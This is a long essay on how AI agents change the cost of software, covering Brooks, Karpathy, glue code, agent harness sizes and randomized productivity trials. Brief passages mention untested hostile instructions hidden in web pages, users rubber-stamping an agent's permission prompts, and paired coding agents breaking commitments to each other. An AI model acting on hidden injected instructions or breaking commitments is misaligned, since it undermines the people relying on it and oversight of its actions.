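Companies also have good reason to work on their bottlenecks, and Allen Pike's small company did so one by one. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to Jones and Tonetti, argues that their model spreads innovation across all tasks, whereas people would direct it at the bottlenecks. It also questions whether numbers fitted to past data will still hold if AI comes to act as a digital worker. The same doubt applies to the elasticity of 0.25, which comes from data on autocomplete,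 a tool that doesn't help with review.

However, review may be harder to automate than coding. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, notes that Google already uses AI to comment on code for tens of thousands of its developers, so parts of review can be automated. But if one model writes a change and another approves it, the approval may add little independent evidence. Requiring a person to read every line, though, limits output to what people can read. Bhati proposes matching the checks to the risk. A documentation fix might need very little checking, while a risky change would need separate security and dependency checks, tests, approval from the people responsible for that code, and a trial release to a small group of users.

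That seems sensible for the invoicing firm. It could have a person closely review changes to tax and payments, and rely on automatic tests for a new font. The saving depends on how many changes are low-risk and whether the firm can identify them in advance. The missing division by 100 in the first section, for example, would have looked like a very small change.

Adding agents is no substitute for adding reviewers. Bhati cites CooperBench, a set of more than 600 collaborative coding tasks from Stanford and SAP, on which pairs of agents did about 30% worse than a single agent doing both halves of the job. The paired agents communicated poorly, broke commitments and misjudged what their partners were doing. Better models may well fix this, but for now the result suggests that coordination, one of the kinds of effort in the upper layers, takes effort for agents too.

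### Brooks's own remedies

Brooks did think people could make progress on the essential difficulties, and one of his remedies was to build quick prototypes. He wrote that clients usually don't know what they want, and can't specify a modern program completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it. If an agent can build a prototype in an afternoon instead of weeks, the invoicing firm can give a shop owner two billing schedules to try, and find out what the owner means by "every month" before it sends any bills. Cheap code is then more valuable than Brooks's argument first suggests, because it lowers the cost of deciding what to build, which he considered the hardest part of the job.

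Brooks also noted that prototypes perform the main tasks but usually skip the exceptions and invalid inputs. A shop owner who tries one for ten minutes will notice a bill on the wrong day, but probably won't think of the customer who moves to another country between placing an order and returning it. A firm that aims for no more than one bad bill in 10,000 has to handle such cases.

Brooks's most radical suggestion was to buy software instead of building it, because customers who share a program share its cost. This counts against Geoffrey Litt's prediction that firms will build what they now buy. If a thousand shops share a $100,000 program, each shop's share is $100. A shop that builds its own version for a hundredth of the original cost still spends $1,000, so a hundredfold fall in costs isn't enough by itself to make building cheaper. The shop might still build its own if the shared program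 fits badly or the seller charges far more than each shop's share of the cost.

### Which difficulties need a person

Brooks called a difficulty essential if it was inherent in the software. In 1986 it was safe to assume that essential difficulties would be expensive, but that no longer follows, because a person isn't necessarily needed to deal with them. The tax rules of twenty countries are just as complicated when an agent reads them, but the firm pays for the agent's tokens instead of a week of an engineer's time. The law will keep changing, but each change may cost less to put into effect. Brooks also counted software's invisibility as a difficulty, because people can't use their talent for pictures to understand it. That may be less of a problem for a language model, which can work directly from the text.

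Some of the work still depends on people, however capable the agent is. Only the shop owner knows whether a customer who pays late is an old friend who should never get a stern reminder. An agent can ask, perhaps more patiently than an engineer would, but the owner has to answer, often after considering the question for the first time. Somebody also has to accept the risk of changing the payment system. A firm could leave that decision to an agent, but its bank and customers might object.

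The amount of human work left will vary between products, and it affects the final cost more than the price of code does. Suppose people spend 50 hours finding out what the shops want and 100 hours approving changes, and agents do everything else. The invoicing service then costs 85% less, not counting the cost of running the agents. If people instead have to do half the work outside the components, the saving is 65%.

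## The case that value moves to AI components and the code that connects them

The arguments so far concern how much human work is still needed to make a product that is itself ordinary code. Others expect trained models to replace more of the code inside the product, so that customers' money goes to the companies that supply those models or make them usable. The best-known account of how models displace code comes from Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former director of AI.

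### Programs learned from examples

In the essay *Software 2.0* (2017), Karpathy called hand-written code Software 1.0. In Software 2.0, people collect examples of what a program should do and choose the rough design of a neural network. An optimizer then searches for weights that fit the examples. Weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine what the network does. The examples serve as source code, which training compiles into the finished network. When the network gets a rare case wrong, the team adds more labeled examples of that case instead of editing a line of code.

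Karpathy expected this method to spread wherever people can check results often and with little effort but can't easily write down how to get them, as in speech recognition. He also warned that a team may have to choose between a 90% accurate model it understands and a 99% accurate one it doesn't, and that networks can fail silently, for example by picking up biases from their training data.

Karpathy's June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)* added Software 3.0, in which the program is a prompt, a plain-English request to a language model. The invoicing firm could read emailed orders by writing rules for every layout, training a network on old emails and the orders they led to, or writing a one-paragraph prompt telling a language model what to look for. The prompt is by far the quickest to produce, but the firm then pays for computing every time an email comes in.

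### Tesla's Autopilot

Karpathy's main example is Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. When he worked on it, neural networks recognized what was in the camera images, and a large amount of C++ code did much of the rest. As the networks improved, they took over jobs such as combining the views from several cameras over time, and Tesla deleted the code that had done those jobs.

Tesla later went much further with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Musk said version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 had "basically none", according to InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*. The January 2024 release note, described in 42HOW's *End-to-End*, claimed only that one network had replaced more than 300,000 lines for driving on city streets. Tesla did not complete the switch until the end of September, according to Fortune (2025).

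Tesla trained the network on millions of video clips, and Musk said the training hardware cost millions of dollars. Faults also became harder to fix directly. During Musk's demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign and rolled over the line, and a Tesla colleague remarked that only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop. An engineer could have changed a written rule about stop signs, but a network that learned from human drivers presumably needs different examples, more training and another round of tests.

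A product can still be far from reliable after a model has replaced most of its code. According to tracking-site data cited by Fortune in January 2025, the cars averaged 40 miles of city driving per critical intervention, up from 21. Those figures are too old to describe today's cars.

Autopilot is therefore good evidence that a model can replace a very large program, but it gives little reason to think that doing so is cheap, because much of the cost moved to data, computing and testing. Tesla could pay for these itself, whereas the invoicing firm would almost certainly rent a model from another company and write code to connect it.

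### Glue code and the 95% estimate

The claim that such connecting code dominates AI products goes back to *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015). They argued that teams can build and launch a machine-learning system fairly quickly and cheaply, but that it is difficult and expensive to maintain. They gave several reasons, which also apply to the invoicing firm's email reader.

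One is entanglement, which arises because a trained model weighs all its inputs together, so changing one can alter how it uses the rest. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Something similar can happen with a prompt. If the firm adds a sentence about customers who order by the dozen, the model may start misreading orders given by weight. Where several models work together, improving one can make the whole system less accurate if that model's remaining errors now coincide with the others'.

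A model also gains users its makers don't know about. Suppose the email reader saves its results in a shared file, and a colleague starts using it to forecast demand. When the firm changes the reader, the forecasts shift and nobody knows why. The firm may become afraid to improve the reader.

Hidden feedback loops are even harder to find because they run through the outside world. The firm might use one model to decide which late payers get a reminder, while a shop uses another to decide who may buy on credit. Reminders change how people pay, which changes the records that the credit model learns from. That model's decisions then change who owes money and needs a reminder. Each model's behavior can drift even though neither team has changed its code.

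Finally, a team that uses a general-purpose package has to write code that puts data into the form the package requires and converts what comes out. That code works only with that package, so trying another one becomes expensive. Sculley and colleagues recommended wrapping packages in a common interface, and suggested that writing one's own version might sometimes be cheaper.

They offered the famous estimate in support of that last suggestion. In a mature system, machine-learning code might make up at most 5% of the code, and glue code at least 95%. They didn't get these numbers by counting lines in any system. The estimate is an informed guess by people with long experience of such systems, and it applies to systems built on general-purpose packages. It covers only the amount of code, not how much time or money each part takes.

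### Products built on language models

The same pattern is easiest to look for in coding agents, because researchers can read the source code of many of them. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, about 512,000 lines according to *SDAD* (2026). *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that its core is a simple loop that calls the model, runs the tools the model selects, and repeats. Most of the code is outside this loop. It determines which actions need permission, shortens long conversations to fit in the model's working memory, stores sessions, and lets users add extensions.

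Liu and colleagues also repeat an estimate that only 1.6% of the code, about 8,000 lines, is "AI decision logic". This figure comes from other people's analysis of the code, though Semafor attributed it to the paper. The estimate excludes the model itself, which runs on separate servers.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, based on the source code of eleven harnesses. A harness is everything in an agent except the model. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a core of roughly 100 lines, while OpenAI's Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million between April and July 2026. Yet on a standard set of real programming problems, the developers of Mini-SWE-Agent reported a success rate of at least 74%, against 69.1% for Codex. The two agents used different models and settings, so these results don't show that the smaller one is better.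 They do suggest that most of Codex's code serves purposes other than solving the problem, and Barbaste and colleagues found that much of it handles safety, the user interface and extensions.

One of Sculley and colleagues' worries has mostly not come true for the eleven agents. None of them runs on a general-purpose agent framework. Their developers wrote their own loops, which is close to the remedy that Sculley's group at Google proposed.

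Evidence from other kinds of product is weaker. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, searched 477 code projects for comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut. These made up 3.95% of comments in language-model projects, 4.10% in older machine-learning projects and 3.23% in other software. The differences are small, and the detector was unreliable. The researchers read 377 comments it had flagged in language-model projects and found that 44% were false alarms. Only 58 of the 159 language-model projects were applications for end users.

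Many of the comments concern problems that only an outside supplier can fix, such as "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3". (A tokenizer splits text into the tokens that suppliers bill for.) *PromptDebt* (2025), a study of 93,142 Python files, found that prompts were the main source of admitted shortcuts specific to language models. So the old pattern seems to recur in prompts and suppliers' interfaces, though nobody has shown that 95% is the typical share.

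Karpathy had the same experience on a small scale. He built MenuGen, an app that turns a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes, and had a demo working on his laptop within hours. Adding logins, payments and a web address took another week, and he spent most of it clicking through other companies' settings pages.

### What an AI component adds to the bill

MenuGen also lost money, because Karpathy gave each new user $5 of credit and every picture cost him something to generate. The invoicing firm's email reader also costs money each time it runs, at the 2 cents per email assumed earlier, while its tax calculator costs almost nothing to run.

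Variable output also makes AI components more expensive to test. A normal test feeds in an input and checks for one correct answer. *AgentAssay* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for agents, because the same input can lead to different answers, and one success or failure may be luck. The tester has to measure how often the agent succeeds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes test systems that run each case 50 times, with spending limits to keep the tests from becoming too expensive.

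High reliability takes many more cases. Suppose the email reader must make at most one error in 10,000. If it makes none in n independent test emails, the firm can be 95% confident that it meets the target once:

(1 − 1/10,000)^n ≤ 0.05

This requires n to be about 30,000. Running the model on that many emails costs only $600, but someone also has to know the right answer for each one. At a minute per email, finding the answers by hand would take 500 hours and cost $50,000 at $100 an hour. Running a few emails thousands of times wouldn't be a substitute, because it wouldn't test the model on unfamiliar layouts. A firm with years of past orders that customers have accepted already has most of the answers.

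The model may well miss the target, in which case the firm needs code to catch its mistakes. If the model misreads one email in 100, and checks catch 99% of the misreadings, one email in 10,000 still gets through misread. The checks will also stop some correct orders. If they send 2% of a million emails to a person who spends a minute on each, that time costs about $33,000, more than the model. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls this kind of continuing expense a "stochastic tax" and argues that some of it remains however well the team builds the system.

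The supplier can also change the model. Sculley and colleagues warned that improving one system can harm another that relies on it. For example, if the old email reader always left out the currency and the firm wrote code to add it, a better reader that includes the currency could produce orders that list it twice. The firm can stay on a fixed version while the supplier offers it, but it will eventually have to test the replacement. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what such a change costs a typical firm.

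Many teams may not be paying for this testing yet. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that conventional tests still dominate in agent projects, and that tests for problems specific to agents, such as hostile instructions hidden in a web page, were much less systematic. Today's low spending on AI components could therefore be partly due to teams putting off this work.

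### Why cheap code could make something else valuable

You can't tell from these line counts who gets paid. The one line that divides cents by 100 is a negligible share of the invoicing service's code, but the service is worthless without it. The same is true of the tax calculator and the email reader. When a product needs all its parts, each part is in a sense responsible for the whole value, and the money goes to the suppliers who are hard to replace.

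Economists would frame the argument in terms of complements, which are inputs that people use together. If flights to an island become cheap, more people go, and the hotels on its only beach can charge more. Taxi drivers also get more passengers, but their fares won't rise for long if anyone with a car can become a driver. So cheap flights enrich the people who own things that travelers need and that others can't easily supply.

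For software, the first step is to ask whether cheap code can stand in for the other inputs. With a constant elasticity of substitution σ, and the price of everything else unchanged, the ratio of spending on code to spending on the rest changes by this factor:

(new price of code / old price of code)^(1 − σ)

Suppose spending is split equally between code and everything else, and code becomes 90% cheaper. With σ = 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for autocomplete, code's share of spending falls from 50% to about 15%. With σ = 2, it would rise to 91%, because firms would use cheap code in place of everything else. The argument that value leaves code holds only if σ is below 1, and agents that take over review and design could raise σ.

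A larger share of the cost doesn't necessarily mean more income, either. If writing components became free, requirements and design would rise from 10% to 14% of the invoicing service's lifetime cost, but the people who do that work would still get $10,000. They would earn more only if cheap code led firms to start more projects, and if few others could do the work.

### Model, surrounding system or knowledge of the customer

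The model is the obvious candidate for the scarce input. Karpathy compares AI companies to electric utilities, which build a grid at great expense and then sell power by the meter, and to chip factories, which need huge investment and closely held secrets. He noted that when leading models went down in June 2025, people couldn't work.

But he also pointed out that a customer can switch between AI suppliers much more easily than between power companies. Cursor users can change models from a menu. Barbaste and colleagues found that one open-source agent, OpenHands, can hand its work to Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI interchangeably. Even if customers can't do without AI models, they may be able to replace any one supplier easily, and competition would then keep prices down. Evidence on prices and profits is needed to tell how far it has done so.

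Switching still takes some work, since prompts and workarounds written for one model may not suit another. A firm that has the 30,000 test emails can try a rival model for $600, but without them it is more or less stuck with its supplier.

Some buyers think the system around the model is worth a lot. In June 2026 SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion. But that price covers customers and staff as well as code, and the code seems easy to imitate. Codex has hooks, the points where users can attach their own commands, with names copied from Claude Code, and it can import saved Claude Code sessions. After the leak in March, volunteers rewrote Claude Code's architecture in two other languages, and their version gathered about 100,000 stars on GitHub within days. A rival can't so quickly copy a tool's place in a company's routine, with its approved settings, security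 rules and trained staff.

The remaining possibility is that value moves to knowledge of the customer's problem. *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) tested Claude Code on a single product whose owners had made decisions about how it should work. The agent followed the decisions that were fully visible in the existing code and none of the others. With a tool that supplied the missing information, it followed nearly all of them. Total spending rose by 28%, but the cost per merge-ready task fell by 68%. One product is a very small sample, but agents working on other products are also unlikely to follow decisions they have no information about.

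Investors like this answer. At Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), a partner in the venture capital firm advised founders to build their defenses "from the customer back". *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* also suggests that a founder who can build automatic checks for a specialized field can train a model to do well in it, even if the big AI companies have ignored it. The invoicing firm's tested emails would be a modest example, since they record what customers' messages meant in a form that any model can use.

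I find this the most convincing of the three for an ordinary software firm, but knowledge stops being scarce once it is written down and widely available. The tax rules of twenty countries are public, so knowing them won't protect the firm for long. Knowing how a particular shop treats its oldest customers might protect it for longer, but the shop owner knows this too and can tell a competitor.

### If agents write the glue too

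The weakest part of this view is the idea that connecting code will be valuable because there is so much of it. Agents can write connecting code too, and if they write it well, it will be cheap like the rest of their code. The evidence on structural code bears on how well they write it. Codex grew by about half a million lines in three months, which doesn't suggest that such code is scarce.

There may also be less connecting code to write. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to find and use outside tools, to USB. Before the protocol, developers had to write a separate adapter for every tool. Eight of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied support it. A shared standard doesn't settle what the data mean, though. The order system and the tax calculator could both follow it perfectly while one uses cents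 and the other uses dollars.

Better models could also make much of the surrounding code unnecessary, as Autopilot and the 100-line agent suggest. So far, though, the big coding agents have added more of it. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, so the requests were hardly a safeguard. According to Liu and colleagues, the company responded by building boundaries within which the agent can work freely. A more capable model won't necessarily need fewer boundaries, since it can also do more damage.

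Where a stronger model does remove the surrounding code, the savings may not go to the firm that wrote it. By April 2026, Karpathy (2026) was describing MenuGen as an app that needs "no classical code". A user can give a photo of a menu to a model that takes in and produces images, and get the finished menu back. The company that runs the model now handles the logins and payments that took Karpathy a week, and the user has no reason to pay for MenuGen.

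## Does AI make programmers faster at their tasks?

Karpathy had MenuGen working on his laptop within hours, but nobody knows how long it would have taken him without AI. Randomized trials estimate the difference AI makes by randomly choosing who may use it, or on which tasks, and comparing how long the work takes. Programmers and tasks vary so much that even a good trial has a wide margin of error.

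### Trials of autocomplete

The best-known figure, that AI makes programmers 55.8% faster, comes from a mid-2022 experiment. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelancers to write a simple web server and gave a random group the autocomplete tool Copilot. Among those who finished, the Copilot users took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, so "faster" here means 55.8% less time, or about 2.3 times the speed. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of time savings that fit the data, is 21% to 89%.

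The task suited Copilot. The server didn't have to handle real network requests, the freelancers could see all twelve tests their code had to pass, and Copilot's model had probably been trained on many similar programs. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. Each company gave Copilot to a random part of its staff before the rest. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed about 26% more pull requests a week, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. The estimates for the three companies ranged from 18% to 54%, and only Microsoft's was clearly above zero. Between 30% and 40% of developers never tried the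 tool, so the average gain among everyone offered it was smaller. At Microsoft, newer and more junior developers gained the most.

However, the amount of work in a pull request varies. A developer who splits one job into two pull requests doubles the count without saving any time.

In summer 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues avoided this problem by giving 96 Google engineers the same task (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The engineers had to add a message-logging service to ten existing files they hadn't seen before. Half had AI features that completed code, adjusted pasted code and turned written instructions into code. The engineers with these features averaged 96 minutes, and the rest averaged 114. After adjustment for differences such as seniority, the best estimate was that AI reduced the time by 21%, but the interval ran from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase. A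 21% reduction allows about 27% more tasks in the same hours, which is close to the result from the three companies.

### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 developers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

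Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were defined before the toss, developers couldn't change the result by splitting tasks or writing longer code. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

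They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each. The measure was:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. The 19% estimate adjusts for task difficulty because, based on the developers' own predictions, the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder. Without that adjustment, the gap in average times was 34%.

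Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

### Why AI slowed them down

The developers were free to ignore the AI, so it is odd that having it available slowed them down. They must have misjudged when it would help, accepted some delay because the work felt easier, or used it more than usual because they were in an experiment.

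Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers expected too much from AI, which may have led them to use it where it cost them time.
- They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated, and developers said that AI does worse in such code.
- The output was unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean it up.
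- The AI didn't know the project's unwritten rules and history.

The screen recordings fit this account. When they used AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing output.

The evidence on ten other explanations was mixed or unclear. Four concern the trial itself: developers may have overused AI because they were being studied, the tasks were shorter than usual, developers chose the order of their tasks, and heavy AI users may have declined to take part. With AI, developers may also have done more than a task required, traded speed for ease, or submitted poorer first versions that needed more work after review. They may also have been less skilled with the tools than most users, lost time waiting for answers, or missed better ways of prompting. The evidence on lack of practice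 is mixed. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

Becker and colleagues found evidence against the last six factors: an unfamiliar editor, cheating or failing to use AI, dropped tasks, their measure of time, their statistical method, and outdated models.

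The slowdown may well be real for these developers yet a poor guide to other work. Someone fixing code they have never seen has much more to gain from an AI that can explain it, as Alderson found with programs whose original developers had left. The best public models' time horizon has also grown many times longer since March 2025, when it was only about half the length of the trial's average task. Even during the trial, early experiments suggested that unsupervised agents could often get the core of such tasks right, though they left out documentation, tests or the required formatting.

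### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

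METR calls these results only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had grown. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours but a person twenty. Another finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

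Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. All ten then take 16 hours instead of 20, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. This is why METR thinks its estimates are probably too low.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because many developers switched to another task while an agent worked on the first and then couldn't say how long either had taken. Some also reported that the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI.

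In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated how much the missing tasks might matter. The time saving was 6% across the whole sample, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled the ones in the sample that gained most, the true saving would be about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favor a large effect, but this kind of adjustment cannot account for tasks unlike any in the sample, such as one that AI would shorten from twenty hours to two, a saving of 90%.

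The table puts the trials on the same scale by converting the 26% rise in pull requests into time per task, assuming that developers worked the same hours.

| Participants | When | Main tools | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 freelancers | 2022 | Autocomplete | −56% | −89% to −21% |
| 4,867 company developers | 2022–23 | Autocomplete | −21% | −32% to −6% |
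| 96 Google engineers | 2024 | Autocomplete and written instructions | −21% | −40% to +3% |
| 16 open-source developers | Early 2025 | Cursor | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same 16 | From August 2025 | Agents | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 other open-source developers | From August 2025 | Agents | −4% | −15% to +9% |

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers (2026)* notes that the productivity studies it reviews all tested completion or chat tools. METR's two trials are the main exceptions, and nobody seems to have published a randomized trial of the agents available in late 2026. Such a trial may be hard to run because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

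Pooling the older studies doesn't solve this. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 productivity studies published between 2022 and 2025 and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. This means a typical programmer with AI would do better than about 63% of programmers without it. The gain varied widely by setting, from 0.73 in laboratory experiments to 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Neither of the last two was distinguishable from zero.

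Maier and colleagues also found that the average barely changed as they added newer studies, and suggest that the gains may not come from better models. That seems too strong, because a running average changes slowly when it still includes all the early studies, and theirs ends in 2025. The gap between laboratory and workplace results is more informative, since we would expect such a gap if AI helps most with short, self-contained tasks in unfamiliar code.

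### How fast programmers feel

In METR's first trial, developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. The freelancers who wrote the web server erred in the other direction, guessing that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. Across the research as a whole, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) found that studies of opinion were largely positive, while objective measurements included many more neutral and negative results. The studies used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, so two that both report a "gain" may have measured different things.

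For *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) gave Copilot to a randomly chosen group of engineers at a large software company for three weeks. Afterward, the engineers found AI coding tools more useful and enjoyable than before, but their trust in AI-written code had not increased.

Programmers report much larger gains now. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, about a quarter of them software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. For March 2025, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times. METR's trial measured a slowdown during a period that included that month, but with different people and tasks.

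There are several reasons to discount these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold or greater gain in value on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

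What people will give up for AI is in some ways better evidence than what they say about their speed. Asked a hypothetical question, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. Some developers turned down paid work in METR's second trial because they would have had to do half of it without AI. Developers clearly value the tools, but that may be because the tools make work easier or more fun, which doesn't necessarily make software cheaper.

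### Tasks that people would have skipped

Researchers can also look at what people did with AI and estimate how long it would have taken without it. METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate, from summaries of the transcripts, how long an experienced engineer would have needed, and compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. The person with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while most of the others ran little more than one.

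These figures are more like upper bounds than estimates. Compared with 34 human estimates, the model's were typically off by a factor of two or three, and usually too high. Its estimates were also for a generic engineer, but METR's staff mostly do work they specialize in and would have been faster than that without AI.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It counted the days on which one of 41 core contributors produced work that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI. These rose from 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. On about three quarters of days in the later period, the work would still have taken less than 12 hours without AI. Epoch AI inferred working days from when contributors recorded their changes, so several days' work recorded at once could be counted as one day's.

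Both methods overstate the gain in value, because people take on different tasks when AI makes some of them quicker. Suppose an engineer at the invoicing firm uses an agent to build a chart of late payments in an hour. The chart would have taken 20 hours by hand, but the firm would have paid for at most two. A transcript study would show a twentyfold saving. But nobody would have made the chart without AI, so the firm has gained at most two hours' worth of value for one hour of work. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks". In a sample of eight pull requests from one employee, they made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken by hand.

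METR (2026) shows how to bound the real gain from AI. For example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents.

- The old work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 8/6, or 33%.
- If the engineer still spends half the day on each, the new work is four documents and eight pull requests. By hand it would have taken 12 hours instead of eight, a gain of 50%.

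The gain in value is between 33% and 50%. The 33% leaves out the benefit of doing more pull requests now that they take less time. The 50% counts each extra pull request as worth the full hour it used to take, although the engineer never chose to spend that hour on it. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The gap between the two limits widens as AI gets faster. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old work, 200% on the new work and 124% in value.

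This makes large increases in code hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates that each researcher became about 2.5 times as productive as a result. A simple economic model gives a gain of 2.8 times, the square root of 8, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle figure of 1.83 before taking the square root lowers the gain to about 2.1 times.

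Kwa's calculation also casts some doubt on the low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, that Demirer and colleagues estimated for autocomplete. Even at 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would have to write code about 114 times as fast to explain an eightfold rise in code output, and would spend only 3.5% of their time writing it. Kwa finds that implausible and thinks the elasticity is at least 0.5, which would let more of a gain in coding reach the final result. Alternatively, much of the extra code may be worth very little.

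### From task time to unit cost

In the invoicing firm's budget, writing components and structural code takes 400 of the 1,000 hours. If AI cuts that time by 18%, as it did for METR's returning developers, the firm saves $7,200, or about 7% of the lifetime cost. If its engineers write code three times as fast, as the median survey respondent claimed, it saves about $26,700, or 27%. With the 19% slowdown from early 2025, it would spend $7,600 more. The saving could be larger if AI also speeds up maintenance, and many of the tasks in METR's trials were bug fixes in old projects.

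The firm also has to pay for the AI. An 18% saving on a two-hour task is about 22 minutes, worth $36 at $100 an hour. An agent that costs $50 for the task would make it quicker but more expensive.

The labor cost of a task depends on how much time the engineer spends on it, rather than how long it takes to finish. If an agent works alone for three hours and then needs 20 minutes of an engineer's attention, the firm pays for 20 minutes of labor plus the agent's bill. Trials that time one task at a time can miss this difference, which is probably the best reason to think they understate what agents save.

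But the trials also leave out some of the time a change takes. METR counted the time developers spent responding to reviewers but not the reviewers' own hours, which may rise if AI gives them more code to read. The developers also stopped counting when their changes were accepted, so the totals exclude any later repairs and the wait before the code reached users.

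## Do faster tasks lead to more finished software?

In three large studies from 2026, developers with AI submitted more code changes. Two of the studies also covered finished work, which increased less, by about 30% in one and no more than 12% in the other. None of the three was a randomized trial, so the researchers had to estimate what the same people would have produced without AI.

### Developers on GitHub

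Demirer and colleagues, who built the six-layer model of software production, tested it on more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had started using AI tools. They identified the developers through Microsoft's records of Copilot use and through traces in public code, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts. They compared each developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after starting with that developer's output in the 11 weeks before.

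That comparison isn't enough, because people tend to pick up a new tool when they are about to be busy. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had been about as active in the preceding weeks. They went back a year because developers who seem to work without AI may be using it privately, and those who really don't use it may be less active in general. But anything else that changed between the two years can then look like an effect of AI.

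| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unsupervised agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
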